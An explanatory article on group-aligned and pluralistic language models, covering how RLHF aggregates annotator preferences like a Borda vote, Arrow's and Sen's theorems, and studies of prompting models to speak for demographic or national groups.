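# Language models that represent particular groups, and their effects on the rest of society

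## What does it mean for a language model to represent a group?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. People ask these assistants contested questions about politics, religion or how a city should use its streets, and people disagree about what a good answer would be. Some researchers respond by building group-aligned models, which follow the preferences of one group rather than those of a whole population. Others try to make a single model represent several groups. Both projects need an account of what it takes for a model to represent people, and more than one has been proposed.

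### Where a model's answers come from

Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text in many voices, since many people wrote the text it was trained on. It makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions.

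Fine-tuning is further training that changes the parameters of an already trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with the answers they want, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit this step with much of what makes a model usable in conversation.

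Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number meant to reflect how much people would like it. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then on summaries in 2020 and on general assistants in 2022. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

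Prompting steers the model through the text it receives, without changing its parameters. That text might be an instruction, a description of a person whose views the model should adopt, or a few of that person's earlier answers. Prompting takes little compute, and a user can change whose views the model adopts from one conversation to the next.

### Why "whose values?" comes up at all

Standard post-training aims at one target. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that RLHF implicitly fits a model to the "average" preference and so treats disagreement between people as noise. This does no harm for arithmetic, but when annotators split on a question, training has to favor one answer, and the mathematics makes the model favor it more strongly than the annotators did.

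Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard result. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π_base is the probability before training, r is the reward, and β grows as developers loosen the penalty. Suppose 55 of every 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives the two equally often. A reward model of the usual kind then puts A about 0.2 above B (the logarithm of 55/45). With β at 1, the trained model gives A 55 per cent of the time, which is just the annotators' split. With β at 10 the figure is 88 per cent, and with β at 20 it is 98 per cent. A slim majority in the data has become nearly the only answer that users see.

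It also matters who the annotators are and who instructs them. Ziems and colleagues note that annotators do the ranking while a project manager or a client often decides which values take priority, and that most users have little say in either. The resulting defaults reflect some people's opinions more than others'.

One could reply that a model has to have some default. Dierking and colleagues accept this, provided that users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it stops once it learns that the user is vegan. On that view, a narrow default is unacceptable only if users can't steer the model away from it.

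### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that people might want from a model when they ask it to reflect several views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. The example has three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access.

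Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a particular time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. On car-free streets, the model would have to present all three positions, which it could do in one reply. Even a very good argument for exemptions alone would not meet this standard.

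The hard part is deciding which views belong in the Overton window. A developer could poll people and set a minimum level of support, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a low one produces false balance by presenting fringe views as equal to common ones. Stating how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues remark that models were bad at this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes one small model trained to cover the window directly, whereas an earlier system used one model to merge views from several others.

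Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. For example, a model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility should reason consistently from that priority when discussing car-free streets. A change in the answer isn't enough to show that the model is being faithful, because it can respond to a label with a stereotype. A broad label ("answer as a Muslim would") also risks flattening the group, which means portraying it as more uniform than it is. Someone also has to decide which perspectives to permit. A group-aligned model can be described as a steered model whose perspective is fixed in advance, though its builders may also want it to reproduce the range of opinion within the group.

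Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a specified population does. If 50 per cent of residents want broad expansion, 30 per cent want exemptions and 20 per cent want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions over many separate conversations. Researchers need this when they use a model to pilot a survey, but it would be odd in a customer service agent, whose replies should not vary at random. The model would also reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how often people give each answer.

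One model may not be able to satisfy all three kinds of pluralism. If 20 per cent of people hold a position, an Overton-pluralistic model mentions it every time, while a distributionally pluralistic model gives it in one conversation out of five.

### Which people?

A figure such as "half of residents" depends on who is counted. It leaves out commuters from the suburbs, and a national poll on the same question might give quite different results. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist that anyone claiming a model represents people name its reference population, the people whose measured opinions determine whether the model is right. For example, Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a question from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans about federal spending on education: 53.8 per cent called an increase a top priority, 34.0 per cent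 important but not a top priority, 8.2 per cent a lower priority, and 3.9 per cent said the government should not do it. A model that matched those shares would represent that American sample on that question, but it might still be far off for Americans over 65 or for Germans.

The possible targets differ in more than size:

- A country is comparatively easy to survey, but its average, or what passes for its dominant norm, can hide a great deal of disagreement.
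- A demographic group, such as women under 30, brings some of that disagreement into view. Each further split (by religion, then by income) leaves fewer respondents, and at some point the measured difference is mostly sampling error.
- A community, such as an online forum, may share practices and norms and may cross national borders. Its members often choose to join, so a demographic label is a poor stand-in for it.
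- An individual is a different sort of target again. Predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a model captures the disagreement around that user, and matching a population's shares does not produce the right reply for any particular member of it.

With a reference population in hand, one can measure the fit. A common measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

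TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap, and it equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that shows its main weakness. People in a group choose among three answers in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model gives them in the proportions 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Only 0.1 of the probability would have to move, so the distance is 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose, however many times it is asked. A model that answered in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would also be at distance 0.1, but it would still give all three answers.

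Averages can also mislead. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size favour car-free streets, a model that swaps the two figures still matches the population's overall support of 50 per cent. The distance for the whole population is therefore zero, although the distance for each group is 0.6.

### What post-training does to the range of answers

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that post-training damages distributional pluralism in particular. In 2024 they compared base models with post-trained versions on questions from international opinion surveys and on a 120-item personality questionnaire. They measured how far the models' answers were from people's using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is smaller when two distributions are more alike. The distance from Americans' answers rose after post-training from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version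 of Meta's LLaMA2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. GPT-3 was the exception. Its distance from Americans' answers hardly changed, and its distance from people's answers on the personality items fell. However, it was unclear whether one of the two available GPT-3 models was really a post-trained version of the other. Sorensen and colleagues called the evidence initial and asked for larger tests.

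Those tests support part of the finding. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, using a scale where 0 is no better than uniform guessing and 100 is a perfect match. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points, but only on questions where people largely agree. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. Overall, tuned models above roughly 10 billion parameters beat their bases. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about real-world distributions, also found that tuned models matched or beat their bases in every family, though all of them did poorly.

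How well a model appears to represent a group depends heavily on how it is asked. Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from their token probabilities, but had the tuned models state percentages in words. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested giving answers and describing their distribution separately. They instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. On 100 opinion questions, the combined answers the model gave in the role of 100 different people had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once for percentages. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage, the distance from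 target distributions stated in the prompt grew from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 at the end of post-training. A tuned model can therefore estimate fairly well how a population divides and still give nearly every user the same answer. That estimate may be enough for a survey researcher, but not for someone who wants the model's ordinary conversation to reflect a population.

Training can also make a model harder to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models adapt to examples in the prompt, such as a few of one person's survey answers. Instruction tuning made accuracy significantly worse in 35 of 76 comparisons and better in 7. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon took the trained side by default on nearly every question, and with more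 training they increasingly failed to take the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer belonged to the other side. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability. This training is more one-sided than any general assistant's, but it is fairly close to what the builder of a group-aligned model might do.

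Narrowing is not inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models and found that one lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and the other in DPO, which suggests that the breadth of the training data matters as well as the method. Jo fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on survey distributions instead of single correct answers and cut its average error on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13, measured by Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far apart the answers lie on the scale. That was a single workshop study, but *Spectrum Tuning* found a similar result with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Training on many people's varied answers often brought these models closer to human distributions than their base versions were.

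### People outside the group

Suppose the technical problems are solved, and a motorists' association commissions a model that matches its members on every question about streets, in each age group and with no minority view missing. Members use it to write to the council, and the council keeps the streets open to cars. The decision affects cyclists, shopkeepers and children on their way to school, none of whom used the model. Ziems and colleagues call such people indirect stakeholders and give the example of patients whose doctor uses a model to take clinical notes. Even a model that represents its group accurately can therefore have an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the choice. Total variation distance does not measure this effect, because the people affected are not in the reference population.

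## Why not train one model on everyone's preferences?

A model that suits motorists can still affect cyclists, so a developer could instead recruit annotators who represent the whole population, pool their comparisons and train a single model by RLHF. But even with a perfectly representative sample, training has to combine conflicting choices into one score per answer, and the method used to combine them determines whose preferences prevail.

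### Pooled feedback is already a vote

A procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice is called an aggregation rule. Developers who use RLHF rarely pick one explicitly, but the usual reward model contains one. It is a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring answer y to answer z (written y ≻ z) depends only on the difference between their rewards:

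P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If all annotators had the same tastes and their choices differed only through random slips, training on enough data would recover the rewards behind those choices. When annotators really disagree, there may be no rewards that reproduce the data, so training finds the closest fit.

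Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, explain what that closest fit amounts to. Take one prompt and a pool of candidate answers. The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the pool:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)]

where P is now the actual share of annotators who prefer y to z, and E_z is the average over the pool. In the ideal case, the trained reward r* ranks the answers exactly as their Borda scores do. The ideal case requires that the data show the true split of opinion on every pair, that the reward model can score each answer independently of the others, and that a finite best fit exists. (A small penalty on large rewards guarantees the last of these.)

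The proof is short. Training minimises the average of −P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs from the pool. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which gives

E_z[σ(r*(y) − r*(z))] = Borda(y)

for every answer y. In words, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for an answer equals the real one. Once the pool and the trained rewards are fixed, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r*(y) for every answer. An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

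The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. If the candidates are equally common in the pool, ranking them by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Borda's rule agrees with the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 51 per cent of residents rank a broad expansion of car-free streets first, exemptions second and no change last. The other 49 per cent rank exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion last. Broad expansion wins 51 per cent of its comparisons, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. Exemptions win 49 per cent of comparisons against broad expansion and 100 per cent against no change, an average of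 74.5 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks exemptions first, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards them.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, because an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable beats one that a narrow majority loves. Many people would call that a sensible result for a shared assistant. The classic objection is that the rule also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

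Real reward models depart from the ideal case because they calculate every score from shared parameters, so correcting one answer's score can disturb another's. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features can therefore rank two answers in the opposite order from every annotator. The proof constructs a population for which this happens, so it doesn't show how often it happens in practice. Preparing the data differently can also change the voting rule. Some developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict, which results in Copeland's rule, where answers are ranked by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. That rule would pick broad expansion in the streets example.

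### What the comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* and used it to study hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. If developers pool labels without recording who gave them, both the annotator's identity and the criterion the annotator had in mind are hidden context.

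They imagine a company that trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college. It asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. Suppose these customers make up 80 per cent of users and each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant would then raise the average benefit by 3.2 units, even though 80 per cent of users would prefer an answer without it.

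The Borda score loses the intensity of preferences because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show, it equals the average of an answer's percentile in each annotator's own ranking. For both a student who can't afford college without the grant and a student who finds the topic mildly boring, the score therefore reflects only where they rank the answer.

A better algorithm can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that learns only from such comparisons will, for some population, fail to rank answers by average benefit, however much data it has. The learned order does match average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of well-behaved random noise to every answer independently. Annotators' tiredness might have that effect, but income changes the value of one particular kind of answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove a related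 limit in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. When people's choices are noisy, no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward, even with just two annotators and two answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave full weight to how strongly people feel could end up serving a small group with extreme preferences.

They also tested reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then gave the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to extract harmful content. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful reply 52.4 per cent of the time, and one trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7 per cent of the time. A model trained on both halves, without being told which criterion applied, did so 25.1 per cent of the time.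 The researchers then trained reward models on both halves to estimate a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. The best of these models preferred the harmful reply 13.4 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The experiment tested conflicting instructions rather than conflicting groups, but in both cases the reward model is trained on pooled labels that don't record which instruction or group each one came from.

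Because the pooled labels are votes, annotators also have a reason to vote strategically. Someone who wants one answer to win can rank its closest rival below answers they like less, which lowers the rival's Borda score.

### One set of preferences, several winners

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, asks whether a representative group of annotators could train a single model democratically. He gives an example with three answers. Thirty per cent of annotators rank them 1, 2, 3, from best to worst; 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. The winner depends on the rule:

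| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 30, 45 and 25 per cent for answers 1, 2 and 3 | Answer 2 |
| Instant runoff (drop the answer with fewest first places and transfer its votes) | Answer 3 drops out, then answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45 | Answer 1 |
| Borda (2, 1 and 0 points) | 85, 120 and 95 points for answers 1, 2 and 3 | Answer 2 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head majorities) | One each | Tie |

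Mishra writes that plurality chooses answer 1 and "majority rule" chooses answer 2. His numbers give the reverse if majority rule means an instant runoff, as his mention of a majority "in a ranked choice" suggests. The correction doesn't affect his point that reasonable rules disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with an example of 23 voters in which three well-known rules produce three different winners.

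Copeland's rule produces a tie because each answer wins one comparison and loses one. Answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it arises here even though every annotator has a consistent ranking. Whichever answer a model gives, there is another that most annotators would have preferred.

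In the ideal case, a reward model would put answer 2 first, with an average win rate of 60 per cent against 47.5 for answer 3 and 42.5 for answer 1. But the ranking depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains three wordings of answer 1 instead of one, and annotators are evenly split among the wordings. More of answer 3's comparisons are now with answer 1, which it usually beats, so its average rises to 58.75 per cent. Answer 2 usually loses to answer 1, so its average drops to 52.5. Answer 3 now comes first, although the annotators' preferences among the three answers have not changed.

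Language models write many of the candidate answers for RLHF, and they often produce the same answer in several wordings. Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward learning is sensitive to such near-duplicates. To illustrate this, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but those that mentioned art ranked first after the researchers added near-duplicates.

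Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share roughly the weight that one answer would have had, and in the Paris test the rewards hardly changed. The test was synthetic, and Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how often duplicates cause trouble in real datasets. Halpern and colleagues also remark that the guarantee holds only relative to someone's choice of when two answers count as similar.

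### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule would avoid all these difficulties. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no rule can meet a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable. He considered rules that take a ranking from each of a finite number of people and return a collective ranking of three or more alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives the conditions these names:

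- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

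Any rule that meets four of these conditions breaks the fifth. Majority voting on each pair fails social ordering, as the cycle in Mishra's example shows. Borda's rule always gives a ranking, but it fails independence. In the same example, it places answer 2 above answer 1, but without answer 3, answer 1 wins by 55 to 45. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) strengthen the theorem in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They show that a rule that meets all the conditions except the ban on cycles must sometimes produce a cycle through every alternative, which leaves no overall ranking.

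Unlike in Arrow's setting, developers using RLHF see only a sample of people and questions. Qiu (2024) proves in *Representative Social Choice* that similar impossibilities still arise when questions have three or more possible outcomes, but finds that majority voting works well when there are only two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is more cautious, calling Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Arrow's alternatives form a fixed list, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs that are related to one another, and the model changes while developers collect the data.

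Mishra infers that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically. Two companies whose annotators have identical preferences could end up with different models, so he wants developers to publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users. The disagreement between rules is enough to support this recommendation, even without Arrow's theorem. The theorem also doesn't mean that a single annotator must control a shared model, since Borda's rule gives every annotator equal weight and sacrifices independence instead. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that rules based on rankings have to relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes.

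### Sen's theorem

Amartya Sen's result, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), concerns individual rights. Some choices seem to be one person's business, such as the colour of their own walls, whatever the neighbours would like. Sen asked whether a society can respect such rights and also respect unanimous preferences. He required three things:

- Unrestricted domain, as in Arrow's theorem.
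- Weak Pareto: society doesn't choose an alternative if everyone prefers some other available one.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people each have a pair of alternatives over which their own preference is decisive, so that society doesn't choose the one they like less when the other is available.

No procedure that always makes a choice can satisfy all three. As Mishra points out, Sen's proof doesn't require a complete collective ranking or independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas Arrow's requires both.

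Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude may read it, Lewd may read it, or nobody may. In Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020), Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and likes it least if nobody does. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that Lewd wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to read the book, while Prude thinks the book does less harm if he reads it than if Lewd does.

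Prude has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He prefers nobody, so Prude reading it is ruled out. Lewd has the same right over his own reading, and he prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, so nobody reading it is ruled out. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so weak Pareto rules out Lewd reading it, and society has no option left to choose.

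Mishra adapts the example to two annotators who rank three statements about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), and its agenda is complicated and fits neither description (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. He argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and concludes that this conflicts with the Pareto condition.

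The rankings as printed produce no conflict. A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1, so a model that gives answer 2 breaks no unanimous preference. It also respects B's preference for 2 over 3. To reproduce Sen's pattern, B would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3. Both annotators would then prefer 1 to 2, and each answer would be ruled out in turn. But B's favorite would then be the statement that the party is fascist, which is the opposite of the view Mishra gives him. The error is in the example and doesn't affect Sen's theorem.

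Another weakness of the example is that Sen's rights cover private matters, and what a shared assistant tells millions of people about a political party isn't private to either annotator. The theorem fits better when the choice is about what an assistant says to one user, as in Mishra's case of a student who doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist.

### Does each group need its own model?

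Mishra concludes that RLHF cannot align one model with everyone, and that developers should build models narrowly aligned to specific groups of users. He expects a family of models for different tasks and groups. The theorems support this conclusion less than he suggests. Sen showed that no procedure can guarantee both rights and unanimity for every possible set of preferences. Mishra writes that any model trained by RLHF will therefore be misaligned with every user in some respect, but this doesn't follow. No theorem is needed to see that many users will dislike something in a shared model, mostly because they want different answers to the same question.

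Splitting the population doesn't remove the need for a voting rule either. Members of the motorists' association disagree, and as soon as two of them can rank three answers in any order, Arrow's theorem applies to the association too. A narrower group helps only if its members' preferences are similar enough to rule out the combinations of rankings that cause the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes this solution, which gives up the unrestricted domain, the assumption that any combination of rankings is possible. For example, if nobody ranks exemptions last on the question of car-free streets, the majorities on the three positions cannot form a cycle. But this may be just as true of the whole city as of the motorists. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* notes that restricting the domain is also a standard way out of Sen's conflict.

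Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that the theorem assumes rankings with no way to compare one person's gains with another's, and that allowing some comparison makes more rules possible. A single pairwise choice from each annotator can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart. People could still disagree about whether one person's 20 units of benefit are comparable to another's.

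A model can also avoid choosing one winner. A maximal lottery, which Halpern and colleagues discuss as a response to cycles, picks answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it in expected majority margin. For Mishra's preferences, the probabilities are 50 per cent for answer 1, 40 per cent for answer 2 and 10 per cent for answer 3. Alternatively, a developer can accept a rule that relaxes one of Arrow's conditions, such as Borda's rule.

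Separate models are therefore one response among several. They have an advantage when people want different things and can have them without getting in each other's way. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a party that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up for dinner, which spares the minority a meal they would hate. They also warn that splitting may divide people unnecessarily and that models with different goals may conflict when they interact. Separate models probably wouldn't resolve Sen's conflict, since Prude objects to what Lewd reads on his own. Some decisions also can't be split. If the US federal government wants one system whose decisions affect every citizen, giving each group its own model doesn't settle which one the government should use.

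## Can a prompt make a model speak for a group?

An operator can get different answers for each group from one shared model by stating in the prompt whom it should speak for. The prompt may contain only the group's name, or it may add a biography or a record of what members said in a survey. Researchers have also steered models by altering their activations, the numbers a model computes as it generates text. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the result depends on what the model already associates with the group and on what it can infer from the new input.

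### Naming the group

The shortest prompt of this kind consists of a label and a question:

> Pretend that you belong to a motorists' association. Should the city expand its car-free streets?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested such labels in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 American groups defined by traits such as party, age, income and religion. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

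Many of these answers lie on a scale, which total variation distance ignores. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" gets the same distance as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore numbered the answers from 1 to N and used the Wasserstein distance W, which counts how far along the scale the probability would have to move. Their alignment score is the average over all questions of

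1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)

so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

Without a label, the base models came closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberals, the well educated and high earners. For example, the base model davinci scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with those earning $100,000 or more. The post-trained text-davinci-003 scored lower with both groups, at 0.692 and 0.708, but was closer to the high earners. All nine models matched people over 65 and the widowed poorly.

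The researchers then asked models 500 contentious questions, using labels to tell them which of 22 groups to speak for. The label was given as the answer to an earlier survey question, as the reply to a question about the speaker's background, or as an instruction to pretend. For each question, the researchers kept the version that came closest to the group's real answers. This makes prompting look more effective than it would be for an ordinary user, who wouldn't know which version to choose. Even so, the gains were modest, and most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had represented worst were still represented less well than the others.

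Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same for countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They tested one Anthropic assistant on GlobalOpinionQA, their dataset of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, its answers became, on average, most like those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. When the questions were in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

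Some large errors do not show in the average. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of both Russians and Americans called it unacceptable. The unprompted model gave that answer 0.8 per cent of the time, and with the Russian label it did so 73.9 per cent of the time. The label took the model from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. With the label, the model chose "morally acceptable" 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.1 per cent of Russians. The model's explanation mentioned traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Researchers call this kind of error caricature, meaning that it exaggerates what distinguishes a group from others.

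### Adding a biography

A persona prompt describes one member of the group in more detail, often in the first person:

> I am 68 and live in a suburb. I drive everywhere, I vote in every local election, and I belong to a motorists' association. When the council asked whether to expand car-free streets, I answered

The unfinished sentence suits a base model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used prompts like this in *Out of One, Many* to make GPT-3 stand in for Americans. They wrote a backstory for each of thousands of real survey respondents and gave GPT-3 the same tasks as those people.

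The best-known test concerned presidential votes. The backstories came from the American National Election Studies and contained up to ten facts, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. In GPT-3's answers, support for the Republican candidate was 39.1 per cent in 2012, 43.2 in 2016 and 47.2 in 2020, compared with 40.4, 47.7 and 41.2 per cent among the respondents. GPT-3's choice matched each respondent's own in 85 to 89 per cent of cases. In another test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought a person had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's.

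Argyle and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 has many biases rather than one, and that a suitable backstory brings out the bias of a particular group. To estimate the vote of a whole population, they combined the model with a survey:

P(vote) = Σ P_model(vote | backstory) · P_survey(backstory)

The sum runs over all the backstories. The survey supplies the mix of people, which matters because the internet users who wrote much of the training text are not a representative sample. If the model is wrong about how people with a given backstory vote, the survey can't correct that.

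These results are less impressive than they look, because the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes. Agreement was 97 per cent for strong partisans but 74 per cent for weak ones in 2012 and 2016. For independents who leaned towards neither party, it was between 53 and 62 per cent, compared with 50 for a coin toss. All the main comparisons also include a backstory, so they don't show whom GPT-3 would have resembled without one or how much the backstory helped.

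### Text about a group and text by it

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They attribute the difference partly to their choice of task. They used questions on which groups differ, asked for free-text answers and compared individual answers as well as averages.

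The researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to, as when a White participant wrote what a Black person might say. The researchers also told 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 answers from each source for each identity and question, then used six measures to compare whether a model's answers were closer to members' answers or to the imitations.

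For a question about what it is like to be a member of the group in America today, four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the figure was 32 out of 48 for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues call this misportrayal. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

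Wang and colleagues propose that the training data explains these results. Web text rarely identifies its author. When a phrase such as "the Asian person" appears, the surrounding text is about that person, and an outsider is at least as likely to have written it as a member of the group. A group label in a prompt therefore leads the model to draw on text about the group, much of it written by outsiders. White Americans rarely remark on being White, so other people may have written much of the text that mentions it. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not examine the training data.

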